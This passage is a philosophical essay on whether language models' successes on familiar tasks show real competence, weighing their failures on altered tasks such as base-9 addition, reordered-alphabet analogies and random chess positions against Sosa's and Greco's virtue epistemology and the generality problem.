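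The remaining cause is interference from another process inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. After a network had learned a general method for addition, answers it had memorised earlier could still disrupt its performance on new sums. The disruption ended only when further training removed the memorised answers.

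Interference is hard to place among the four diagnoses. It can make a model fail even when the model has the right method, but it comes from the weights, so it isn't a passing condition like drunkenness. It is more like a driver's habit of keeping to the right, which makes her dangerous in Britain although she can steer well. If some prompt reliably suppresses the interference, a tester can treat it as a problem of shape. If only retraining removes it, the model has a good method but isn't disposed to succeed, so by Sosa's definition it doesn't yet have the competence.

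### Whether the distinction can excuse any failure

A defender of a model could blame every failure on some missing condition. If she never had to say which condition, or could name a new one whenever the model failed another test, nothing could count as evidence that the model lacked an ability.

However, a proper excuse commits her to a prediction. If she says GPT-4 failed because it had no room to write out its steps, it should succeed when it has room. If it still fails, she has to give up that excuse. She can propose another, but she also needs positive evidence that the ability exists, as with the glass in styrofoam.

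If interference excuses a person's grammatical mistake, it should be able to excuse a model's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the practice of discounting people's mistakes as performance errors while counting models' mistakes against their competence. It relates this practice to what Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. If we count models' mistakes, we should also count those that people make under matched conditions.

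Showing that a model failed because it lacked a condition rather than an ability doesn't make the model more useful. A model that needs special settings for every task may have extensive innermost competences, but it will rarely be in a position to use them. An ordinary user who asks for a sum in base 9 gets the wrong answer whether the model never learned to add in that base or only lacked a larger budget.

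Millière and Rathkopf think that the most direct way to find out whether an outside cause is responsible is to look inside the model. Millière and Buckner give the example of an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using that information. For base 9, one could look for the part of the model that carries digits in base 10 and check whether it is also active, but overridden, when the model fails. Finding such a part wouldn't be enough, since networks can contain structures that contribute little to what they do.

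### A dispute over altered alphabets

A long-running disagreement about analogies shows how hard the procedure can be to carry out. In a *letter-string analogy*, one string changes and the solver must change another in the same way. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded college students on several types of analogy, including this one.

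Two critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, replied in *Response* (2023) with problems that stated a reordered alphabet and used larger steps between letters. On several types of problem, GPT-3 solved fewer than a tenth, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as they did on the other versions. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet.

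Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 28 reordered alphabets and several made of symbols. They also gave 263 people 14 problems each. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75.4 percent right, GPT-3 got 48.8 percent and GPT-4 got 45.2 percent. People's accuracy hardly varied with the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet they were given, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of familiarity.

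Unlike the models, the people tried an example problem and saw its solution before they began. This might explain part of the difference between people and models. It is less likely to explain why the models did worse with altered alphabets than with the ordinary one, because they had no example in either case.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the models had failed at counting, not at analogy. Suppose a reordered alphabet contains the run *k w b f z t* and, later, the run *q a h v g m*. If *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, then *k w b f* should become *k w b t*, because the last letter moves two places forward in both cases. To find this answer, a solver has to work out how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar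 list, and language models were known to count poorly.

Webb and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Without being told to, it often used code to find the letters' positions. With code, it was about as accurate as the people they tested, and GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Judging by their error counts, the version with code solved 40 of 60 problems when letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. It did about equally well with a new alphabet, so it was probably not recalling published problems.

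In terms of the four diagnoses, Webb and colleagues claim that GPT-4 had the seat for analogy but was in a poor situation because it lacked a tool for running code. But they changed more than its access to that tool. They told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could also reason in writing. The two versions also had different prompts and temperatures. To isolate the effect of code, they would have needed a version that could reason in writing but could not run code.

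One detail does support their explanation. GPT-4 with code failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the step and wrongly took it to be one place. In the tenth, it used code and got the answer right. It could reason in writing in all ten, so code seems to have made the difference, although ten problems are very few and GPT-4 itself chose when to use code.

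Even if code was what GPT-4 needed, it may have done more than remove an obstacle. Counting from 0, the code turned *q a h v* and *q a h m* into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. Once the letters are numbers, the alphabet's strange order no longer matters, and a model that could handle only familiar sequences might do equally well. This resembles translating a base-9 sum into base 10 before asking the model to add, except that GPT-4 thought of the translation and carried it out itself, which deserves some credit. The result shows that GPT-4 with code could solve these analogies, but not that GPT-4 without code had a general ability that poor counting had masked.

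Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks are also a problem for the counting explanation. They asked the models which letter came next or before in an altered alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. A solver who can do that has most of what she needs when letters move only one place. Millière and Rathkopf, who are more sympathetic to the explanation, point out that solvers still have to keep track of the number of steps, and that this may be easier for people because they can look back at the alphabet.

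### Failures that counting does not explain

Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles that don't require finding letters in a list. Each was a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the missing number is 6. In the original puzzles, the blank was always at the bottom right. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the original puzzles and two variants.

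| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Blank in a random position | 77.1 | 47.7 |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so GPT-4's skill didn't depend on familiar numbers. But moving the blank cut its accuracy by about 33 percentage points. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it probably hadn't misread the puzzle.

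A defender might offer a new excuse based on the position of the blank. When the blank comes last, the model only has to predict the next item in the text, as it was trained to do, but when the blank comes earlier, the model has to fill a gap in text it has already read. One could test this excuse by letting GPT-4 reason in writing and seeing whether its accuracy recovered. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts without chain of thought and left models trained to reason for later work.

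Restoring a favourable condition can also raise a score without revealing any ability. In another of Webb and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third. Lewis and Mitchell found that it was correct in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. The order doesn't change the question, so it is part of the situation. But putting the right story first would be a poor way to reveal GPT-4's competence, because a model that simply preferred the first option would also score higher.

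## How widely a competence should be defined

When a model correctly answers that 27 + 15 = 42, we could attribute the answer to a competence at adding, at adding in base 10, or at answering common two-digit sums. But a model can have one of these competences and lack another, so whether we call it competent may depend on which one we mean.

GPT-4's scores show how much the choice matters. With chain of thought, it got 98.2 percent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. Suppose we ask how reliable it is at *adding in the base that the user states*. If 99 percent of the questions are in base 10 and the rest are in base 9, its reliability is

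0.99 × 98.2 + 0.01 × 38.6 ≈ 97.6 percent.

If bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16 are equally frequent, it is

(60.2 + 38.6 + 98.2 + 56.5 + 74.0) ÷ 5 = 65.5 percent.

The model is the same in both cases, and only the mix of questions has changed. Mixing in equal shares of three-digit and four-digit sums would lower the second figure to 46.7 percent. If a competence required 90 percent reliability, GPT-4 would have this one when 87 percent of questions were in base 10 and the rest in base 9, but not when 85 percent were in base 10. It could therefore lose the competence just because its users asked more questions in base 9.

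Sosa's formula avoids this oddity because a competent subject must be likely to be right about *any* proposition in the field. GPT-4 therefore lacks a competence at adding in the stated base, even if people rarely mention base 9. But the formula doesn't determine which field to choose, and GPT-4 plausibly satisfies it if the field is two-digit sums in base 10.

### One answer under several descriptions

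Buhr and colleagues argue that whether a performance is apt depends on how we describe it. In an example they take from Sosa, a swimmer in the open sea has to choose one of 360 directions. He guesses, swims straight and reaches land. Sosa calls this success apt to some extent, because the man knew not to swim in circles. Buhr and colleagues think it is simpler to say that his swimming was apt and his choice of direction was lucky.

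Adding in a stated base also has two parts, since the model has to use the right base and then add. If a model always adds in base 10, whatever base the user states, its adding may be apt when a user asks for 27 + 15 in base 10, but the instruction plays no part in its using the right base. GPT-4 did not ignore the instruction entirely, since a model that did would have scored zero on the base-9 sums.

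So someone who attributes GPT-4's answer of 42 to a competence at adding in base 10 doesn't contradict someone who says the answer manifests no competence at adding in whatever base the user states. But this creates a problem when we ask whether GPT-4 *knows* that the answer is 42. If a true belief counts as knowledge whenever some description makes it apt, almost every true belief will count, because such a description is nearly always available.

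A person's intentions can help us decide how widely to define a competence. Buhr and colleagues discuss Simone, a trainee pilot in Sosa's work who can't tell whether she is flying a real plane or using a simulator. Her shot may succeed if she intends only to hit the target in front of her, but fail if she intends to hit a real enemy. A language model, however, may have no intentions, and users who type in a sum rarely say which skill they are relying on.

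### The generality problem

Philosophers have discussed a similar difficulty for decades as the *generality problem*. It arises for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a process that reliably leads to true beliefs produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. A particular sequence of events in her eyes and brain produced her belief. That sequence happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a *type* of process can be reliable, and this sequence belongs to countless types:

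- forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable;
- judging that a maple is near from the characteristic look of its leaves, which is much more reliable; and
- identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although in this case the obstruction is a window.

Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified.

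Conee and Feldman set three conditions on an answer. It must be principled, so a reliabilist can't pick whichever type gives the verdict she wants in each case. They compare picking types this way to explaining that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then deciding what makes a horse suitable after the race. The answer must also give plausible verdicts. Finally, it must appeal to the reliability of processes and not bring in another standard, as it would if the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". After reviewing proposals that draw on common sense, science and context, they conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

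The generality problem is an objection to process reliabilism, a theory of justification, but it also applies to virtue epistemology. Sosa replaces processes with dispositions, which he defines by a field and a set of conditions. One true belief can manifest many dispositions, just as one sequence of events can belong to many process types. To decide whether the belief is apt, we have to say which disposition counts as the competence.

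Michael Bishop argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that a version of the generality problem affects all plausible theories of justification. If someone defends a belief by pointing out that she formed it in a reliable way, any theory has to explain why the reliability of *that* way matters, when her belief also came about in many other ways. Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* by separating the problem that process reliabilism faces from the demands that Bishop places on everyone. If Bishop is right, the dispute over base 9 remains, but it is less of a reason to prefer some other theory of knowledge.

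### Too narrow and too wide

If we can define a competence narrowly enough to cover only the cases where a performer succeeds, every success becomes creditable. For example, GPT-4 is perfectly reliable at *two-digit sums that GPT-4 gets right*. Sosa recognized this problem in 1991, when he wrote that reliabilists must exclude processes that only ever produce one output, or that someone has artificially selected so that their outputs are true.

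Defining a competence too narrowly is a greater danger in arithmetic. Conee and Feldman consider the proposal that the relevant type includes only processes that share all the causes that led to the belief. A type this narrow always produces the same belief, so if that belief is a necessary truth, such as that 27 + 15 is 42, the type can never produce an error. Suppose a model answers 42 to this sum only because 42 is a common number in its training text. By this standard, the model would be as reliable as a person who adds carefully, because that exact process always gives the right answer.

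A bad method can count as reliable if its type is defined narrowly, even when the belief it produces is not a necessary truth. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Jones identifies elms by numerology. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Only elms have that number of notches, so this exact process never goes wrong. Yet Jones doesn't know what elms look like, and he would presumably misidentify other trees using the same numerology.

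The opposite danger is defining a competence so widely that nobody has it. No person can add two numbers of a million digits each in her head, and few could do it on paper without a mistake, so nobody could add if competence at addition covered all sums under all conditions. Sosa's example of good eyesight leaves out hard cases. Its field includes whether a surface is green or square, but not whether it is chartreuse or has a thousand sides.

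### Limits on a range cut to fit

A useful limit on the range of a competence should rule out "sums that GPT-4 gets right" as a range, without requiring anyone to add million-digit numbers. Four proposals are worth testing on three cases: adding in base 10, moving legally in familiar chess positions, and using a *lookup table*, a stored list of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers with their sums. Given 27 + 15, a program finds the row for that pair and prints 42. It is correct for every pair in the table but can't answer 127 + 15.

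| Proposed limit | Adding in base 10 | Familiar chess positions | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A community can use the range in generalisations | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The range meets the standards of a domain | Passes for everyday arithmetic | Fails for playing whole games | Fails for everyday arithmetic |
| The range suits people's interests and environment | Passes for most users | Passes for studying openings | Passes if every number has two digits |
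| A single basis explains the successes | Probably passes for GPT-4 | Unclear | Fails |

Sosa's 1991 answer, as Conee and Feldman report it, is that a type of process matters if the believer's community can usefully generalise about it. This rules out "sums that GPT-4 gets right", because users can't tell whether a new sum belongs to that range without first finding out whether GPT-4 will get it right. The generalisation therefore doesn't help them decide whether to trust GPT-4's answer. "Sums in base 10" is much more useful, because anyone can recognise one in advance. Two-digit sums are also easy to recognise, and a chess player can often tell whether a game is still in a well-known opening.

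As Conee and Feldman object, people can usefully generalise about several types at once, so this demand doesn't identify a unique one. "Two-digit sums in base 10", "sums in base 10" and "sums in any stated base" are all easy to recognise. The demand excludes the worst cases but doesn't settle the dispute about base 9.

In an earlier chapter of the same book, Sosa adds that a subject must not be grossly defective compared with a relevant group, normally humanity. She would be defective if she had a much lower chance of success than the group, or if she succeeded only in a very restricted field, in a very restricted environment or under conditions that rarely occur. The lookup table does badly by this standard, because people who can add two-digit numbers on paper can usually add three-digit ones. A chess player who could move legally only in well-known openings would do badly too. A model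 that could add only in base 10 would do better, since few people are fluent in any other base. But Sosa lets the group vary with context, and if we compared GPT-4 with models from 2025 instead, its trouble with base 9 might look more like a defect.

In later work Sosa relies more on domains of human performance, such as sports, games and professions. He told Marshall that each domain has its own aims and competences, and that values from outside a domain don't affect how good a performance in it is. Domains can also divide, as when competition archery is distinguished from bowhunting because a hunter has to choose which shots to take. According to Buhr and colleagues, Sosa holds that a competence must reach a threshold of reliability, and that interesting competences "require a broader field of accomplishment".

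Chess illustrates this limit well. Games eventually leave the familiar openings, and someone who then makes illegal moves can't play chess, however well she has learned her openings. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 17.0 percent of positions reached by random legal play. If its errors were independent, it would make ten legal moves in a row in such positions only about 16 percent of the time. It did far worse with pieces scattered at random. A defender can argue that those positions lie outside the domain because many of them could never occur in a game, but that argument doesn't apply to positions reached by legal play.

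It is less clear which conditions competence in arithmetic should cover. Everyday arithmetic is almost entirely in base 10, but programmers also use bases 8 and 16, in which GPT-4 was much less reliable. Whether GPT-4 could "add" therefore depends partly on whether we judge it by what a cashier needs or by what a programmer needs. Its score in base 9 doesn't matter much by either standard, because neither job requires base 9.

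Sosa also has a standard for knowledge outside any specialty. He told Marshall that people need some assurance that other people's beliefs are likely to be true, including those of strangers they ask for directions, and that our shared humanity supplies a minimum standard. A language model is often in the position of such a stranger. However, people's skills go together in familiar ways. For example, a person who adds long numbers well in base 10 can usually learn base 9 in a few minutes. GPT-4's skills did not go together in the same way, so a user who judged it by her experience of people could easily expect too much.

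**Interests and environments.** John Greco treats abilities as relative to environments, and allows people's interests to influence how widely an ability is defined. A person might be able to recognise barns on ordinary roads but not in a district full of barn façades. On this approach, a shopkeeper who says GPT-4 can add and a teacher of number systems who says it can't might both be right. A chess coach who wants help with openings and an opponent who wants a full game might disagree in the same way about whether it can play chess. In a doctoral thesis, Ball (2015) finds contextual elements in Sosa's own early theory.

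This approach explains why people talk past each other about language models, but it credits the lookup table with competence too easily. In a shop where customers buy two items at a time and every price has two digits, the table can do everything the shopkeeper needs.

Conee and Feldman object to Mark Heller's view that context picks out the relevant type of process. Context sometimes does this. If Jones has just listed three ways of starting his old car, and then says that the process he used is reliable, we know which types he has in mind. But people who say that someone knows something usually haven't listed any processes, and they may be wrong about which one occurred. Jones might deny that Smith knows what bird she saw because he thinks she identified it from a glimpse in poor light, when in fact she recognised its song. Similarly, a user may assume that a model worked through a sum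 column by column when in fact it recalled the answer. Which process the model used doesn't depend on the user's interests, although they can determine which questions matter to her.

Sosa's 2007 definition requires a competence to have a basis in the performer. One could strengthen this by requiring a *single* basis to explain her successes across the competence's whole range, so that a set of unrelated tricks would not count as one competence. Different performers could still have different bases. Sosa says that Martians might see colours and shapes as we do, even though their eyes worked on different principles.

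The lookup table fails this test. It finds every answer in the same way, but whether an answer is right depends only on the content of its own row. Changing one row makes the table get one sum wrong, whereas damaging the part of an adding procedure that carries from one column to the next makes the procedure get every sum that needs carrying wrong. Researchers could test a language model in this way by disabling a small part of it and checking whether related answers fail together.

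Having memorised some facts can't rule out competence, though. Children memorise the sums of single digits, and adults rely on those memories whenever they add. The difference is that a hundred digit sums and a rule for carrying are enough to add numbers of any length, while a table of 8,100 stored answers covers only those sums. GPT-4's success with four-digit sums in base 10 suggests that its method was more like the child's than like looking up answers in a table. Chess is less clear. Claude moved legally in most of the positions reached by random play, so it wasn't only repeating known moves. But it did much better in the openings, possibly because it combined a general grasp of the rules with thousands of remembered moves.

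This proposal has its own generality problem. Conee and Feldman ask whether "the mechanism" behind a black-and-white judgment is the whole visual system, the part that is sensitive to black and white, or only the active portion of that part. For GPT-4, the basis of its answer could be all of its weights, the weights involved in arithmetic, or those that handled 7 + 5. The first option is too broad, since the full set of weights also produces its French, and the last is too narrow. Juan Comesaña tried to solve the original problem by appealing to what a belief is *based on*, such as a piece of evidence. Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that this fails and also commits reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. A physical basis differs from evidence, but it needs the same sort of argument about where it starts and stops.

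Still, this is the only one of the four limits that concerns how a performer gets its answers, and it best explains what is wrong with the lookup table. Sosa gave Marshall the example of a beginner at archery whose hands an expert guides. The beginner may decide when to release the arrow, and so be responsible for the shot happening, without affecting where the arrow goes. The table does slightly more, since finding the wrong row would produce a wrong answer. So it deserves some credit for *retrieving* 42, but the credit for *adding* belongs to whoever calculated the entries.

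The limits could be combined, but anyone who does so should say in advance what each is for. Conee and Feldman criticize Frederick Schmitt, who proposed five constraints on relevant types, for weighting the constraints differently in different cases to get the verdicts he wants. Someone who cites everyday usefulness when GPT-4 succeeds in base 10, and the lack of a single basis when it fails in base 9, is doing the same thing. It is reasonable to let a domain or a community's needs determine which questions matter, and then require a basis in the performer that explains its successes on them. This excludes the lookup table from competence at everyday arithmetic, because its successes stop at two digits, and it probably includes GPT-4. It leaves open whether the competence covers base 9, because that depends on what people need addition for.

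### Whether the training data can set the range

A defender of language models might define a model's field as whatever was common in its training data. This would put base 10 inside the field and base 9 outside it, so failures in base 9 would not count against the model.

Sosa's early work offers some support. He suggests that a person's eyesight is relative to conditions on the surface of the earth, within the variation that people have experienced over the centuries or that she has experienced in her lifetime. If a person's past experience can help to set the range of her competence, a model's presumably can too. But Sosa uses experience to specify the surroundings in which someone sees well, not which questions her eyesight should answer. It would be strange to say that a man who has seen only white swans is competent at judging the colour of white swans but not of black ones.

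Training data can also reflect accidents that nobody would build into a definition. GPT-4 decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 much better than ciphers with a shift of 12, probably because a shift of 13 is popular on puzzle forums. If the forums had settled on 12 instead, GPT-4 might well have been better at 12. "Decoding with a shift of 13" is a convenient description of what it could do, but the restriction to 13 comes from the habits of a few websites.

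The range would also be hard to use. For most commercial models, outsiders can't search the training text, so a user can only guess whether her question is inside the range. Even where the text is open, as it is for OLMo 2, someone has to choose a cut-off for "common", and a developer could move a question across it by collecting more documents. Models also tend to succeed on what is common, so defining the field this way comes close to defining it by their successes. The two definitions still differ, because one can count how often a question appears before testing the model on it, and a common misconception might lead the model to answer a common question wrongly.

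Where training data and people's needs suggest different ranges for a competence, the needs should decide. The best argument for using training data is that the two ranges will often match. People count in tens, so base 10 is common both in the text they write and in the questions they ask. But how often something appeared in training only helps explain why a model succeeds at it, just as hours of practice help explain a pianist's skill without defining what good piano playing is. If programmers began to use base 9 every day, it would become part of the addition they expect from a model, even if the model's training text had been collected years before.

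## The argument that these failures cancel credit, premise by premise

A critic who thinks that GPT-4 deserves no credit for its familiar successes can argue as follows:

1. A success earns credit only if it manifests a competence for the task.
2. Anyone who has that competence also succeeds on variants that the same procedure solves.
3. The model fails on such variants.
4. So its successes on the familiar task earn no credit.

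For example, column addition works in both base 10 and base 9, but GPT-4 did much worse in base 9. The critic concludes that GPT-4 has no competence at adding, and so deserves no credit for answering that 27 + 15 = 42.

The argument is valid only if "competence" means the same thing throughout. The claim about variants is most plausible for a wide competence, such as adding in any base the user states. But a narrow competence at adding in base 10 would be enough to earn credit for the answer 42. If the critic means the wide competence in both places, she shows at most that the answer doesn't manifest the wide one, which a defender can accept. To deny GPT-4 all credit, she has to show that it lacks the narrow competence too.

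### Whether credit requires a competence

Credit requires a competence because lucky successes shouldn't earn credit. If a model correctly answers an addition problem with 42 only because 42 is common in its training text, it hasn't added well.

One might object that a success can earn credit even if the ability behind it is too unreliable to count as a competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Turri holds that even highly unreliable abilities can produce knowledge. Similarly, a baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten earns full credit for each hit. If Turri is right, GPT-4 could earn credit for the 13 percent of unlikely sentences it decoded with a shift of 13, provided it worked them out from the letters.

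A follower of Sosa can reply that three hits in ten is reliable by baseball's standards, and that decoding has a higher standard because the letters fully determine the answer. The critic could also replace "competence" with "ability" in her argument, but the claim about variants would then be harder to defend, because someone with an unreliable ability often fails even at the familiar task.

Sosa and John Greco both hold that knowledge is success through ability, but they describe the link between the two differently. For Sosa, the success must *manifest* the competence, as a glass manifests its fragility when it shatters. For Greco, the ability must *explain* the success, and what counts as the explanation depends partly on context. People tend to cite whatever is abnormal. If a tiger wanders into an apartment building and the residents panic, we say that the tiger caused the panic, although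 the panic also depended on their fear of tigers. People also cite what matters for their purposes. A teacher may tell a student that he failed an exam because he rarely came to class, since he can change that.

The two accounts disagree about a well-known case. A driver passes through an area where all but one of the barns are fake. He happens to look at the real one and believes it is a barn. As Kvanvig (2010) reports in *Sosa’s Virtue Epistemology*, Greco thinks the driver's belief is true rather than false because he happened to look at the only real barn, not because he has good eyesight. Sosa thinks the belief is apt, because the driver used his eyesight competently in suitable conditions.

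A critic who prefers Greco's account could say that GPT-4 got 27 + 15 right rather than wrong because the question happened to be in base 10. That explanation would be natural among testers who use five bases equally often, but strange in a shop, where every sum is in base 10. It would be strange in the same way to explain the panic by saying that people fear tigers.

On Greco's account, then, the failures in base 9 can cancel credit in one conversation and not in another. On Sosa's account, once we have said which competence we mean, whether an answer manifests it doesn't depend on who is talking, so the critic needs evidence about how GPT-4 got its answer.

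Jennifer Lackey's objection to credit theories limits what follows from the critic's conclusion, though it doesn't refute the claim that credit requires a competence. In her example, Morris, a visitor to Chicago, seems to know where the Sears Tower is, although the stranger who told him deserves most of the credit. Lackey also argues that innate knowledge is possible, and that natural selection, not anything the believer did, would best explain why an innate belief is true. If people can know things without earning credit for them, a model might know that the answer is 42 even if the critic is right that it deserves no credit.

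Credit theorists have several replies, but not all of them carry over to language models. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows where the tower is, because Morris would be out of line to state the way without qualification if someone asked him soon afterwards. One could say the same of a model that confidently repeats something it has only read. Greco now treats knowledge gained from testimony as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer, who cooperate to pass it on. This fits Morris's case better than a language model's, because the stranger meant to help Morris, while most people who posted sums online weren't cooperating with a model that would later be trained on those sums.

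### Whether a competence extends to every variant

The claim that a competence extends to variants is most convincing for skills that consist of following a procedure. Someone who understands why we write seven plus five as 12 knows that the 1 stands for a group of ten. Once she learns that the groups now contain nine, she knows enough to write the same total as 13. If she can't, we may suspect that she learned the steps by rote. Teachers set altered problems partly to check for this.

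But human specialists often do much worse on altered versions of their tasks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. Some were middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces. In others, the experimenters had put the same pieces on random squares. The table shows roughly how many pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt.

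| Player | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

Chase and Simon proposed that experienced players see a position as a few *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that they remember as single items. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has to remember individual pieces like everyone else. The master said he had trouble even with real positions that looked "unreasonable".

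This experiment tested only three people, though psychologists long took it to show that a master's advantage disappears on random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest on random boards in all but Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur about once in 600 times. The advantage is small, though. Elo ratings measure chess strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent against him. Gobet and Simon found that players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only one more from random positions.

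Other specialists show a similar pattern. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples, with 903 participants in total, including musicians who recalled shuffled notes and programmers who recalled lines of code in random order. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for publication bias. It was highest for musicians, at 0.69, but Sala and Gobet think this is because the shuffled music was less random than the other material. In some of the music experiments, people had to recall only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave.

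Masters can also have trouble when a normal position is presented in an unusual way. Gobet, in *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, asked 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, to recall positions whose pieces stood on the corners of the squares instead of in the middle. They remembered far less than they did from ordinary boards. Gobet predicted this with a computer model that had to move each piece back to the middle of a square in its "mind's eye" before it could recognise any chunks. A language model that converts a base-9 sum into base 10 before adding has similar extra work to do.

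Everyday skills depend on familiar conditions too. A touch typist who switches to a different keyboard layout has to hunt for keys, and a guitarist playing in an unfamiliar tuning will hit wrong notes until she works out where the right ones are. We still attribute the typist's usual speed to skill, and we still give the chess master credit for remembering a real position. By the same standard, GPT-4's failures in base 9 can't by themselves cancel the credit for its successes in base 10.

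The critic may reply that the master doesn't use the same procedure on a random board. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* gives this some support, since it proposes that experts faced with random boards actively search for chunks, which differs from their normal process. But this reply reveals an ambiguity in the argument, because "the same procedure" could mean the one a textbook describes or the one the performer actually uses.

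Suppose the procedure in question is the textbook's. Column addition is then the same procedure in base 9 and base 10, so GPT-4 fails on a variant that the same procedure solves. But one can also memorise any chessboard by the same procedure, going square by square and noting what is on each. By this standard, the master's poor recall of random boards would show that he has no competence at remembering boards from real games, which is absurd.

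Suppose instead that it means the performer's own procedure. The master's procedure is to recognise familiar groups, which doesn't work on random boards, so his failures there don't count against him. The critic must then show that GPT-4's base-10 procedure would also work in base 9. It wouldn't if GPT-4 adds column by column using remembered facts about base-10 digits. So the critic needs to know how GPT-4 adds before she can use its base-9 failures against it, but that is what she was trying to find out.

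### A master still knows the legal moves

The comparison with chess masters helps the defender much less when the task is to follow a rule. A master who has forgotten where most of the pieces stood on a random board can still say where each bishop may go when looking at it. Remembering positions and knowing the rules are different competences, and only the first depends heavily on familiar patterns.

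The claim about variants is much more plausible for knowledge of the rules. Knowing how a bishop moves means being able to tell, for any position, which squares it can reach. Someone who could name legal bishop moves only in positions she recognised wouldn't know the rule. It doesn't matter here whether we mean the textbook's procedure or the performer's own, because the competence is the ability to apply the rule to any case it covers.

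Claude Opus 4.6's many illegal moves in random positions therefore count against it in a way that the master's poor recall does not. Even the typist on a strange keyboard can look at the letters printed on the keys and type the right words, though slowly. Pleiss and colleagues also found that, at minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5's legal moves in random positions were no better on average than randomly chosen legal moves. In familiar positions, the average loss from its legal moves was about a quarter of the loss from random ones.

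However, minimal reasoning may be more like a glance at the board than a careful look, so a fairer comparison might give a master a few seconds to name a move on each random board. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves. That looks more like the typist hunting for keys, although a typist who takes her time would make even fewer mistakes.

So the claim that a competence extends to variants of a task is doubtful in general but plausible when the rules stay the same. The critic's case is stronger when she cites illegal chess moves, or GPT-4's trouble with reversing unlikely lists, than addition in base 9.

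### Whether the models fail in the relevant sense

Testers can check whether a model fails on the variants by counting wrong answers, so this premise seems the easiest to establish, but each result applies only to the model and conditions tested. GPT-4 did much better in base 9 with worked examples, and by 2025 GPT-5 could follow most simple altered rules without examples. Someone who uses the argument today against the strongest models therefore can't rely on the failures of 2023.

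A defender may blame the failures on poor shape. A critic may reply that GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 than in base 10 after sixteen worked examples, but must then say how large a shortfall counts as failure. It would be harsh to say that a model that scored 97 percent in base 10 and 90 percent in base 9 can't add in base 9.

GPT-4 still got some sums right in base 9. If it had only repeated memorized base-10 sums, it would have scored zero, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the critic's view.

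### Two ways a failure can defeat a claim

Suppose that a student gets full marks on a history test and then can't answer the same questions in different words. One teacher takes the failure as proof that she knows no history. Epistemologists call this *rebutting* defeat. Another teacher concludes only that the marks are no longer good evidence that she knows any history, because the failure is a reason to doubt what produced them. This is called *undercutting* defeat.

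The difference matters because a claim that has lost its support can regain it. If the student then gives a good account of the French Revolution in her own words, the second teacher can believe in her again, while the first would have to admit that he was wrong.

GPT-4's failures in base 9 rebut the claim that it could reliably add in any stated base under the conditions of the test. They don't rebut the claim that it could add in base 10, because a real procedure for base 10 might not work in any other base. But they can undercut that claim. Before the base 9 test, a good explanation of GPT-4's high score in base 10 was that it had learned to add. The failures make that explanation less certain and give us reason to consider others, such as stored answers.

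### How much the failures in base 9 should change our minds

We can use invented numbers to estimate how much support the claim loses. Suppose that there are only three possible explanations of a model's success in base 10, and that each initially has a probability of one third:

- The model has a *general procedure* that works in any base.
- It has a real procedure that works *only in base 10*.
- It has *stored answers* to the sums.

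Now the model fails a test in base 9. Suppose that the probability of this failure is 0.1 if the model has a general procedure, and 0.9 on each of the other explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a general procedure after the failure is

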